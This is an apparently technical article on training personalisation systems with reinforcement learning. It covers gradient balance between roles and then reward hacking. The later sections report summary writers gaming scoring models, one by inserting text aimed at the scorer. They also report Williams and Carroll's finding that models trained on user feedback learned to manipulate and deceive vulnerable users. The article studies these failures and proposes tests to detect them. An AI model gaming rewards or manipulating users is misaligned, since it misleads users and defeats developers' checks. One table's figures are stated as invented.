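The responses also have many more tokens. Under the same assumption of unrelated token gradients, the size of the summary's gradient is $0.02 \times \sqrt{50} = 0.14$, in units of one token's gradient. For a pair of 500-token responses at $\beta = 0.1$, it is $0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} = 1.6$, which is 11 times as large. At $\beta = 0.01$, the responses' gradient falls to 0.16, almost the same size as the summary's.

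These figures are rough, because real token gradients are unequal and related. But they do show that a weighting suited to the voting workflow could be wrong for personalisation. In the voting workflow, the short text outweighed the long ones. In personalisation with a DPO-trained generator, the responses could outweigh the summary, and reweighting by length would make this worse.

Setting the weight $\lambda$ by measuring both gradients is therefore more reliable than setting it from the lengths. Developers would have to repeat the measurement during training, because summaries can become much shorter, as POPI's did, and this alone would change the balance.

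### When roles see different rewards

Rewards can also make one role's updates too large. Standard GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all runs for one problem, then uses the same two numbers for every role. Feng and colleagues show that this can cause the problem when some roles act more often in certain runs than in others.

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation over complete runs. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the same quantities over the outputs of role $k$, with a run counted once for every output that the role contributed to it. Up to a correction that is usually small, the average squared size of the role's gradient is multiplied by

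$$F_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared distance between role $k$'s rewards and the common mean, so the factor is large if those rewards are unusually spread out or unusually far from that mean.

Suppose a system makes eight attempts at a question and seven succeed. A search role acts four times in the failed run, once in one successful run, and never in the others. Over complete runs, the mean reward is 0.875 and the variance is 0.109. Over the search role's five outputs, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16. The factor is

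$$F = \frac{0.16 + (0.2 - 0.875)^2}{0.109} \approx 5.6,$$

so the search role's gradients are about 2.4 times as large as they would be with its own statistics. If it shared weights with the other roles, it would have that much more influence on the combined update.

The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose, Dr. MAS, computes each role's advantage from its own rewards:

$$A_k = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

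This makes the factor equal to 1 for every role.

#### Results with shared and separate models

Feng and colleagues tested Dr. MAS on mathematics, with a solver and a verifier, and on questions that require search, with three roles. The rewards were again verifiable, apart from a small penalty for invalid outputs. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per question and several benchmarks.

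| Task and model | Single agent | Shared, common statistics | Shared, per-role | Separate, common statistics | Separate, per-role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

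Per-role normalisation improved all eight combinations. With shared weights, the gains ranged from about 1 to 4.5 points. The largest gain, almost 16 points, came from separate models on the search task, where ordinary training had failed badly. During that training, the search role's gradients grew until the calculation broke down, and the system learned to stop searching.

That one failure accounts for much of the 15.2% relative improvement reported on search. Without it, the average improvement is about 5%. Feng and colleagues' ablation also used this configuration. Giving each role its own mean raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, giving each its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%, and doing both raised it to 43.8%. These figures mostly measure how well each change prevents the failure, and we may learn little from them about runs that were already stable.

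The evidence on gradient stability also comes from separate models. The published results for shared weights show better accuracy, but they don't show whether the updates became smoother.

With per-role normalisation, separate models did better in three of the four cases, and the shared model did better in the fourth, 62.3% to 60.7%. These differences are smaller than most of those Zeng and colleagues found on mathematics. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways. For example, Feng and colleagues trained whole models instead of adapters and scaled each model's batches to its number of outputs.

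Per-role normalisation does not remove the effect of token averaging. Zeng and colleagues normalised per role in all 36 runs, and the shared adapter still learned more slowly.

#### When the factor matters for personalisation

In the simplest personalised system, each run contains one summary and one response, and both receive the final reward. Each role then has one output per run, so $\mu_k = \mu$, $\sigma_k = \sigma$ and the factor is 1, which means per-role normalisation changes nothing. The same is true if a role acts several times but equally often in every run, as in the PersonaMem-v2 memory system, where every run over the same history requires the same number of memory updates.

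Nested sampling is different, because a summary's reward is an average over several responses. Suppose the variance in reward is 0.04 between summaries and 0.21 among responses to the same summary. Individual responses then have a total variance of 0.25. With four responses per summary, the variance of a summary's average score is

$$0.04 + \frac{0.21}{4} = 0.0925.$$

If training divides the summary's advantage by the spread of individual responses, the factor is $0.0925 / 0.25 = 0.37$. The summary's gradients are about 61% of the size they would have with per-role normalisation. Here the shared statistics make the inference role's updates too small, the opposite of the problem in the search example.

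The factor falls from 1 with one response per summary toward 0.16 as the number of responses grows. Adding responses to make a summary's reward more accurate would therefore also weaken the summary's updates, unless each role had its own standard deviation.

Per-role normalisation enlarges the noise along with the signal. More than half of the summary's variance (0.0525 of 0.0925) comes from chance differences between its four responses. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation does not make the ranking of the summaries more reliable.

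### Users with different reward scales

The same problem can arise between users. Suppose three quarters of users like a style that the model already writes well, and answers for them score between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.7. The other users want something less familiar, and answers for them score between 0.3 and 0.5, with an average of 0.4. The average across all users is then 0.625.

With a common baseline, the smaller group's best answer has an advantage of −0.125 before scaling, while the larger group's worst answer has −0.025, so training would discourage the smaller group's best answer more strongly than the larger group's worst. P-GRPO, a variant of GRPO for personalisation, addresses this by normalising rewards within groups of users. The smaller group's best answer then gets a positive advantage because it is compared with other answers for similar users.

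POPI does not need this correction for its summaries, because each GRPO group contains summaries for only one user. The correction would matter in a system that compared answers written for different users or normalised rewards over a whole batch. It also requires a way to identify the groups, and a rare group may provide too few rewards for a reliable mean and standard deviation.

Normalising by user group and normalising by role solve separate problems. A system with nested sampling could give every user a suitable baseline and still make all the summary updates too small.

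### Do the updates actually conflict?

Unequal updates need not conflict. Let $g_{\text{inf}}$ be the gradient that improves the inference role and $g_{\text{gen}}$ the gradient that improves the generation role. After a small step of size $\eta$ along the inference gradient, the generation objective changes by approximately

$$\eta\, g_{\text{inf}} \cdot g_{\text{gen}}.$$

If the dot product of the two roles' gradients is positive, training one role helps the other. If it is negative, the gradients conflict. If it is zero, the gradients are at right angles, and a small step for one role leaves the other almost unchanged.

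Zeng and colleagues do not report these products, but they can be estimated for the voting workflow from two measurements the paper does report, each role's share of the gradient size and its contribution to the combined update. In the 1.7-billion-parameter mathematics run, the generators' share of the gradient size ranged from 9.7% to 23.6%. If their gradient were at right angles to the aggregator's, they would contribute 1.1% to 8.7% of the combined update. Their measured contribution was 0.9% to 8.5%.

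The generators' contribution is close to the prediction, and the match is similarly close in the voting runs with the smaller and larger models. These comparisons assume that the highest and lowest values of both measures came from the same checkpoints. Strong conflict would have made the contribution much smaller than predicted. The shared adapter's slow start in this workflow therefore seems to come from unequal updates, with little direct conflict.

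The estimate is limited because it describes individual updates, and small effects can build up over hundreds of steps. Noisy gradients over millions of parameters also tend to be nearly at right angles, which could hide a weak but persistent conflict. Finally, the two voting roles both answer the same mathematics problem, so they may have more in common than the tasks of describing a child and explaining a thermostat.

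Mehri and colleagues found some direct evidence of harm in personalisation. Their models tended to get worse at writing responses when trained on reflections. That training covered only the reflections, so no updates helped maintain response writing. A joint objective would include such updates, but they could help only if training gave them enough weight.

### Does reinforcement learning reduce the conflict?

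Reinforcement learning may disturb other abilities less than supervised training does, because it trains on the model's own samples and so mainly changes the relative probability of things the model already writes. Supervised training can push the model towards text that it would almost never produce.

For example, suppose the model gives the desired word a probability of 1%. Supervised training raises the word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, with a gradient of 0.99. If reinforcement learning instead gives the word a reward of 1 and every other word 0, the average gradient is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. This is one hundredth of the supervised gradient because the model samples the word only about once in 100 attempts.

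GRPO narrows this gap when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a very large group, its average gradient for this word would be about 0.1, a tenth of the supervised gradient. In a group of eight, the desired word would usually not appear, so all the rewards would be equal and there would be no update.

Smaller updates protect other abilities partly by making new ones slower to learn. Two roles can still conflict even if each trains on its own samples. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the shared adapter was at a disadvantage even with reinforcement learning in every role.

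#### A generator trained with DPO

The argument applies to the inference role in POPI, which samples its own summaries, but not to a generator trained with DPO, which trains on responses from a fixed dataset that another model may have written. DPO updates the generator on a pair of responses even if the generator would almost never write either one.

The reference model in the DPO loss offers only limited protection against the chosen and rejected responses both becoming less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both probabilities fall. For example, if the log-probability of the chosen response drops by 10 and that of the rejected response drops by 50, the margin rises by 40 and the loss decreases. The lost probability moves to other texts, which are not included in the loss.

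DPO also differs from ordinary supervised training, because its updates get smaller once the model clearly favours the chosen response, and a small $\beta$ reduces their initial weight. How much DPO interferes with shared weights is therefore an empirical question that results for supervised training or reinforcement learning cannot settle.

In the judged form of the objective, the generator samples its own responses, so the argument covers both roles. This is one reason to prefer a judge when the weights are shared, despite its drawbacks. With the pair-based form, a developer could add a KL penalty on answers the generator samples, since POPI's penalty covers only the summaries.

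A useful experiment would train the same shared model with each form of the objective and test both roles separately at regular intervals. It would measure how well the summaries work with a frozen generator, and how well the generator uses a fixed set of good summaries. The overall win rate is not enough because a gain in one role could offset a loss in the other.

### The cost of keeping the weights separate

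In Feng and colleagues' experiments, separate models took only slightly longer to train than a shared one, which weakens one argument for sharing weights. Training three separate three-billion-parameter models for the search task took about 13 hours on four GPUs, compared with 12 hours for one shared model. With seven-billion-parameter models, it took about 26 hours instead of 25 on eight GPUs. Their software keeps only the active model in GPU memory, so the separate models didn't require more GPUs.

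Adapters further reduce the resources needed to keep the two roles separate, because both can use the same frozen base model. A shared model has fewer parts to store and manage, but this is a modest advantage if learning both roles requires carefully balanced training.

Separate weights also allow the roles to use models of different sizes. Feng and colleagues kept a seven-billion-parameter model to decide whether more searching was needed, and used three-billion-parameter models for searching and answering. Accuracy was almost unchanged, while response time fell by 31.6% and estimated cost by 41.8%. In personalisation, a small model could write the summaries and a larger one the answers, as in POPI's transfer tests. With fully shared weights, both roles have to run on the same model, even if one role would work equally well on a much smaller model.

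## Reward hacking through the inferred preferences

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's reward without achieving what the developers wanted, and it can occur even when updates are balanced. The inference role is especially vulnerable because there are no reference summaries to compare its output against. Its summaries are rewarded for their effect on another model's probabilities or scores, and text that doesn't accurately describe the user can also have that effect.

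### Hints that suit everyone

A line such as "This user likes clear, well-organised answers" can lower the preference loss even if every user gets the same line. POPI's results on Roleplay suggest a similar effect. With a frozen generator, training the inference role raised the judge's win rate for the answers from 39% to 55%, but preference accuracy, which measures how well the generator predicts users' choices, rose only from 53.3% to 54.8%, a difference within the margins of error. Some of the gain in win rate comes from undoing the harm done by the untrained model's long summaries, which requires no knowledge of the user. The trained model's summary for the Romanian civil engineer describes what an assistant can do and would fit any other user equally well.

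Judges can reward generic quality too. Each test in *Personalized RewardBench* pairs an answer that meets one user's requirements with an answer that deliberately ignores them. In the main tests, general-purpose reward models had no information about the user, yet the best, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the answer that met the user's requirements in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic. The paper attributes this to an overlap between personal requirements and qualities that most people value. Human raters also found these answers more helpful, giving them average scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, against 4.30 to 4.55 for the others. A system could therefore earn more reward from such a judge without learning anything about its users.

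Swapping summaries between users detects this, but the gap between results with a user's own summary and with a stranger's overstates the benefit of personalisation, because a stranger's summary can mislead the generator. A fairer baseline is the single text that works best across all users. The win rates below are invented.

| Text in the generator's prompt | Win rate against no summary |
|---|---|
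| Another user's summary | 54% |
| The best single text for all users | 58% |
| The user's own summary | 64% |

Here the generic benefit is 8 points and the personal benefit is 6, although the swap alone would put the personal benefit at 10. The result also depends on whose summary is swapped in. If ELIX's five kinds of user are equally common, about one random swap in five is between users of the same kind and changes almost nothing.

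Developers could build the swap into the reward by subtracting what the same summary earns on other users' preference pairs:

$$R'_i(z) = R_i(z) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j(z),$$

where the sum covers $m$ other users. A hint that helps everyone equally then gains nothing. With the pair-based loss this takes little extra compute. However, the subtraction also rewards exaggeration, since a more extreme summary does more damage to the predictions for other users. The subtracted term would need a limit. POPI does not use a reward of this kind, but one described below, BUMP, has a similar component.

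### Text aimed at the scoring model

Any text in the prompt can shift a model's probabilities, even if it doesn't describe the user. The crudest example is a meaningless string that happens to push the model towards the right response. Chen and colleagues looked for such strings in POPI's trained summaries. They found that 99.8% of tokens were among the 50,000 most frequent words in SUBTLEX-US, a database of English word frequencies. The figure for the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American prose, was 98.8%. No token repeated a character three or more times in a row, consisted mostly of symbols, strung together three or more consonants without a vowel, or was longer than 30 characters.

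These checks make gibberish an unlikely explanation for POPI's results, but they cannot establish that the words are true of the user or that the generator's output follows their ordinary meaning. The engineer's summary passes every check, and so would a private convention made of ordinary words, such as the choice between two headings. Scoring better than the Brown Corpus is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that reuses a few stock phrases will stay within a common vocabulary.

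Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case from LinkedIn in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to condense a member's profile, job applications and searches into a short summary. A much larger frozen model then used the summary and a job posting to predict whether the member had applied. Under one version of the reward, a summary described the member as "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields and called the relevance score "extremely high". The text is fluent, but it reads more like an instruction to the scoring model than a description of a person.

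The summary writer also influenced the prediction in other ways. It sometimes added a ranked list of jobs the member might like, and the member's data did not always support the list. Without a limit on length, its summaries grew so fast that Arora and colleagues stopped the run early. They say the summaries grew because a longer text is more likely to contain something the scoring model responds to.

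They countered the lists by giving a reward of −1 to any output with more than one paragraph, because the lists always appeared in a new paragraph. To limit length, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the number of tokens above 150. A summary of 250 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 450 loses 0.9, almost the whole reward for a correct prediction. Both rules control the form of the text. The sentence about the "extremely high" relevance score is in a single paragraph, so the paragraph rule would not penalize it.

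Two tests look at the content more directly:

- A paraphrase test rewrites each summary with the same facts in different words and scores it again. A large drop in reward means that the gain depended on the exact wording.
- A support test removes every sentence that the user signals do not back up, then repeats the scoring. A large drop means that unsupported text was earning the reward.

The second test is needed because a paraphrase of "highly relevant" will probably influence the scoring model just as much. A transfer test could also miss the problem, since many language models may respond to a confident recommendation. Developers could apply the support filter during training to remove unsupported sentences before scoring. This would add a model call for each summary, and the filter would make some errors.

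### Rewards that favour selective summaries

A summary can be accurate sentence by sentence and still leave out most of what matters. Arora and colleagues compared three rewards that differ in how they score the frozen model's prediction:

- The string reward is 1 if the predicted decision is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The log-probability reward also depends on confidence. It is $(2y-1)(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}))$, where $y$ is 1 if the member applied and 0 if not.
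- The listwise reward asks for a ranking of five jobs and scores it with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most weight to the top of the list. Lists with a more even mix of applications, views and skips count for more.

OpenAI's o1 model then assessed the summaries, and human annotators verified its scores and reasoning. Accuracy is how well the member's data support the claims, coverage is the share of data sources the summary reflects, and conciseness is how well the summary avoids repetition.

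| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Log-probability | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Listwise | 89.0% | 78.7% | 96% |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the log-probability reward was particularly easy to hack. They describe a "selection effect", in which the summaries focus on recent activity, because it strongly affects the scoring model's confidence, and neglect subtler information. The lower accuracy and conciseness scores support their general conclusion. The coverage scores do little to support the selection effect, since the log-probability reward's score falls between those of the other two rewards. Coverage may be too coarse to detect the effect, because a source can count as covered even if the summary barely mentions it.

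The string reward did best in practical use. LinkedIn's click-prediction model reached an AUC of 0.769 with summaries trained on that reward, compared with 0.749 for summaries trained on the listwise reward and 0.743 for its usual hand-written features. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.) The paper reports no AUC for the log-probability reward, so all three rewards can be compared on text quality but not on usefulness.

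#### Why this reward encourages overconfidence

The formula suggests an explanation that Arora and colleagues do not test. Suppose a member has a 60% chance of applying for a job, given all the data. The table shows the average reward if the summary leads the scoring model to assign "yes" a probability of 60%, which is correct, or 99%, which is far too high.

| Reward | 60% confidence | 99% confidence |
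|---|---|---|
| String | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability reward at LinkedIn | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Log-probability of the actual outcome, as in POPI | −0.67 | −1.85 |

The exaggeration does not change the string reward, but it greatly increases LinkedIn's log-probability reward and lowers POPI's reward. POPI's reward is highest on average when the generator's confidence matches the true frequency. The problem with LinkedIn's formula therefore does not extend to every reward that uses log-probabilities.

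The limits on the LinkedIn reward may worsen this problem. Arora and colleagues clip the reward to between −4 and 6 to keep training stable. If half of all outcomes are "yes" and the scoring model always gives "yes" a probability near 1, the reward is 6 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 1. A calibrated prediction of 50% would give a reward of 0. The reward can hit these limits often, because when the software leaves "yes" or "no" out of its list of likely tokens, training treats that word's log-probability as minus infinity.

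POPI can still produce selective summaries for a different reason. It scores each group of summaries on one preference pair, so a fact that matters for one question in fifty rarely affects the reward. Developers can check for this by sorting held-out pairs by topic. A summary is selective if it helps on common topics but is no better than a blank prompt on rare ones. Averaging the reward over several of the user's pairs would make it less noisy and, if the pairs cover different topics, weaken the incentive to omit facts that rarely matter.

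### A growing margin with a falling likelihood

The DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely, and a summary can cause this even when the generator is frozen. The child's summary produced a margin of 40 by making the simple explanation more likely and the technical one less likely. A summary that lowered the log-probability of the simple explanation by 10 and that of the technical one by 50 would receive the same reward.

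Training the generator can have the same effect. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $w$ be the weight that DPO gives to the pair. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the three quantities as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{chosen:}\quad & \eta w\,(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r)\\
\text{rejected:}\quad & \eta w\,(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2)\\
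\text{margin:}\quad & \eta w\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2
\end{aligned}$$

The change in the margin is a squared length, so it is never negative, but the change in the chosen response is negative whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_c\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_r\|^2 = 4$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 1.2$, then with $\eta w = 1$ the chosen response falls by 0.2, the rejected one falls by 2.8 and the margin grows by 2.6. This can happen when the rejected response has the larger gradient and the two responses have enough in common that their gradients point in similar directions.

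Developers can detect the problem with little extra effort by logging the chosen response's log-probability, with and without the summary, alongside the margin. They should also sample answers from the generator, because a stable likelihood for one reference answer doesn't guarantee that the model writes good answers.

A direct countermeasure is to add a penalty when the chosen response falls below its starting likelihood:

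$$\ell_i + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, z_i)\big).$$

The helpful summary in the example incurs no penalty, while the other incurs a penalty of $10\lambda$. Switching from DPO to IPO would not be enough, because a generator can hit IPO's target margin while both responses become less likely. The judged form of the objective avoids this particular problem by scoring the answers the generator actually writes.

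### Preference accuracy against judged answers

POPI's preference accuracy also depends only on margins, so comparing it with the judged win rate shows how closely better margins correspond to better answers. The table lists the Roleplay results for all six methods that train the generator. PAL-A and PAL-B are versions of a method that, like LoRe, learns a vector for each user.

| What the generator receives | Accuracy | Win rate |
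|---|---|---|
| Raw choices | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| Untrained summary | 66.1% | 53.5% |
| PAL-A vector | 66.6% | 28.4% |
| LoRe vector | 66.8% | 65.3% |
| PAL-B vector | 66.9% | 33.0% |
| POPI's trained summary | 72.4% | 70.1% |

The first five methods have almost the same accuracy, but their win rates range from 28% to 65%. Three of them learned to separate users' chosen responses from rejected ones, but their answers clearly lost to the unpersonalised base model's. A developer could not tell PAL-A from LoRe by accuracy alone.

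Falling likelihood could explain these failures, but Chen and colleagues do not report the likelihoods needed to check this. Input length is another possible cause of the failure with raw choices, since the frozen generator also did badly with them. Length cannot explain the failure with PAL-A, which adds only a single vector.

Across all 27 combinations of method and dataset, Chen and colleagues find a correlation of 0.80 between the two measures and conclude that they largely agree. The same published figures give correlations of 0.93 on Review, 0.81 on ELIX and 0.34 on Roleplay when each dataset is analyzed separately. The overall correlation is high partly because most methods score well on both measures on Review and poorly on both on Roleplay. Nine methods per dataset are too few for a precise estimate, but the measures agree least on Roleplay, where the users are most complex, and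 real users are probably more like Roleplay's personas than like the five education levels in ELIX.

On ELIX, generator training at $\beta = 0.01$ raised POPI's accuracy but barely changed its win rate. The changes in the two measures differed more at larger values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, accuracy rose by 9 points and the win rate fell by 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, accuracy rose by 8 points and the win rate fell by 6. Both falls are within the margins of error, so they may be due to chance.

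Replacing the margin with a learned reward model does not remove the gap. To test whether accuracy predicts usefulness in practice, *Personalized RewardBench* ranked six reward models by their accuracy on its pairs, then by the quality of the answers they helped produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 when each model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Two older benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, an unrelated ranking would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. These correlations do not support the paper's description of its accuracy scores as a faithful predictor of results.

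### BUMP's ranking reward

Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, take the labelled task out of the reward altogether. Their method, BUMP, trains a four-billion-parameter model to write a profile from a user's history, and a frozen judge scores the profile in two directions:

1. In the forward direction, the judge reads the profile and ranks nine items, one from the user's own later history and eight from other users.
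2. In the backward direction, the judge reads the user's item and ranks nine profiles, one for this user and eight for others.

The reward in each direction is 1 if the judge ranks the right candidate first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. The backward direction works like a swap test built into the reward. If every user had the same profile, the judge could only guess, and the average reward would be 0.47.

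To measure the effect of replacing the task reward, Ju and colleagues trained the same model with a direct reward, which is high when the judge can use the profile to solve the labelled task. They also tested BUMP+, a version that uses harder comparisons, such as profiles of users with similar histories. In every case, a separately trained model then used the finished profiles to perform six tasks from LaMP, a personalisation benchmark.

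| Task and measure | Direct reward | BUMP | BUMP+ | BUMP+ and direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 79.3% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 88.9% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| Product ratings, mean error (lower is better) | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.182 | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.186 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-L | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.443 | 0.447 |
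| Tweets, ROUGE-L | 0.479 | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.486 |

Of the paper's 11 measures, plain BUMP beats the direct reward on three, while BUMP+ beats it on eight, ties on one and loses on two. Combining BUMP+ with the direct reward gives the best result on all 11. The differences are small, and although each figure is an average of three runs, the paper does not give the spread between runs. These results suggest that a ranking reward can match a labelled one on these tasks, and that using both may be slightly better.

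Ju and colleagues did not test whether BUMP's profiles are harder to hack than profiles trained with the direct reward. The closest evidence comes from removing the backward direction, which lowered citation accuracy from 80.9% to 79.9% and left every other measure slightly worse or unchanged. During training on the citation task, the backward reward rose only from about 0.45 to 0.50, so the judge barely did better than guessing. The backward reward therefore put little pressure on the model to write identifiable profiles for that task.

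Ju and colleagues note that without a length penalty, BUMP's reward teaches the model to pad profiles with broad statements that make almost any item look plausible. The penalty starts at a threshold length, and a threshold of 100 tokens gave worse results on every measure than 300 or 400, so a strict limit also cuts useful content. A more fundamental weakness is that the reward can favor details that identify someone without showing what they like. Naming a person's employer, for example, could help the judge pick out the right profile without improving any answers, and it would make the profile more sensitive.

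### Accurate summaries that expose susceptible users

Some reward hacking depends on correct inferences about the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) is an early demonstration, in which language models were trained with reinforcement learning on simulated user feedback. The models reliably learned to get positive feedback through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

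These experiments did not use a separate preference summary, so the following is a prediction about two-step personalisation. If the reward is the user's own approval, a summary such as "rarely questions confident advice" could raise the reward by helping the generator choose which users to flatter or mislead. The summary would be true, specific to the user and in plain English, so it would pass the swap test, the wording checks and the support test, which are meant to detect summaries that fail to describe the user.

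Average results would not reveal the problem either. If a model misleads only 2% of users, a review of conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. Readable summaries offer a better way to search, because developers can group users by what their summaries contain and compare the correctness and safety of the answers between groups. A group with a high approval rate but more false statements than other groups would be a warning sign.

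Williams and Carroll describe continued safety training and filtering by a language-model judge as remedies that may seem promising. If a system writes summaries of users' preferences, developers could also forbid the inference role from recording traits such as gullibility or loneliness, and reward correctness separately from approval. A ban on certain words would be easy to get around, since a phrase like "appreciates reassurance" can convey much the same information as a banned word.

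### A model that supplies its own reward

In most of these experiments, a frozen model supplied the reward, so the summary writer could exploit only weaknesses that the frozen model already had. If the same weights write the summary and score it, training can create new weaknesses. Suppose an update makes the model write "strongly prefers" more often and, as a side effect, makes it respond more strongly to that phrase. Summaries containing the phrase then receive higher rewards, and the next update reinforces the phrase again. Training the inference role alone can be enough to cause this loop when the weights are shared, whereas separate models would both have to be trained.

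How serious this problem is depends on what the reward is based on. In the pair-based form, the user's recorded choice determines which response should win, so the model cannot earn a high reward on new users simply by scoring every response higher. When a model judges its own answers, no recorded choice constrains its scores. GRPO would cancel an equal increase in all scores, but if the model began to score a particular style higher, training would shift towards that style.

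The feedback loop described above remains a prediction, because none of the demonstrated cases isolates a shared model that provides its entire reward. At LinkedIn, a summary writer exploited a separate, frozen scoring model. In POPI's alternating training, two models with separate weights adapted to each other until their summaries stopped working with the original generator. In BLUE, the profile writer scored its own profiles, but these scores supplied only part of the reward.

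Scoring with a frozen copy of the model prevents the judge from changing along with the writer, but the copy keeps any blind spots the writer started with. BUMP's frozen judge and profile writer start from the same Qwen3 model, and Ju and colleagues list self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text like its own, among the biases their method inherits. A judge from another model family would share fewer of the writer's blind spots.

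Developers who want the model to keep scoring itself can at least monitor how its scoring changes. Before training, they can set aside a fixed collection of summaries, including some that are accurate, some that are generic, some that belong to the wrong user, and some that praise the user's relevance without giving any facts. They then have the model score the collection at regular intervals. Because the summaries stay the same, a rise in the scores of the bad ones relative to the accurate ones can only come from a change in the scoring.
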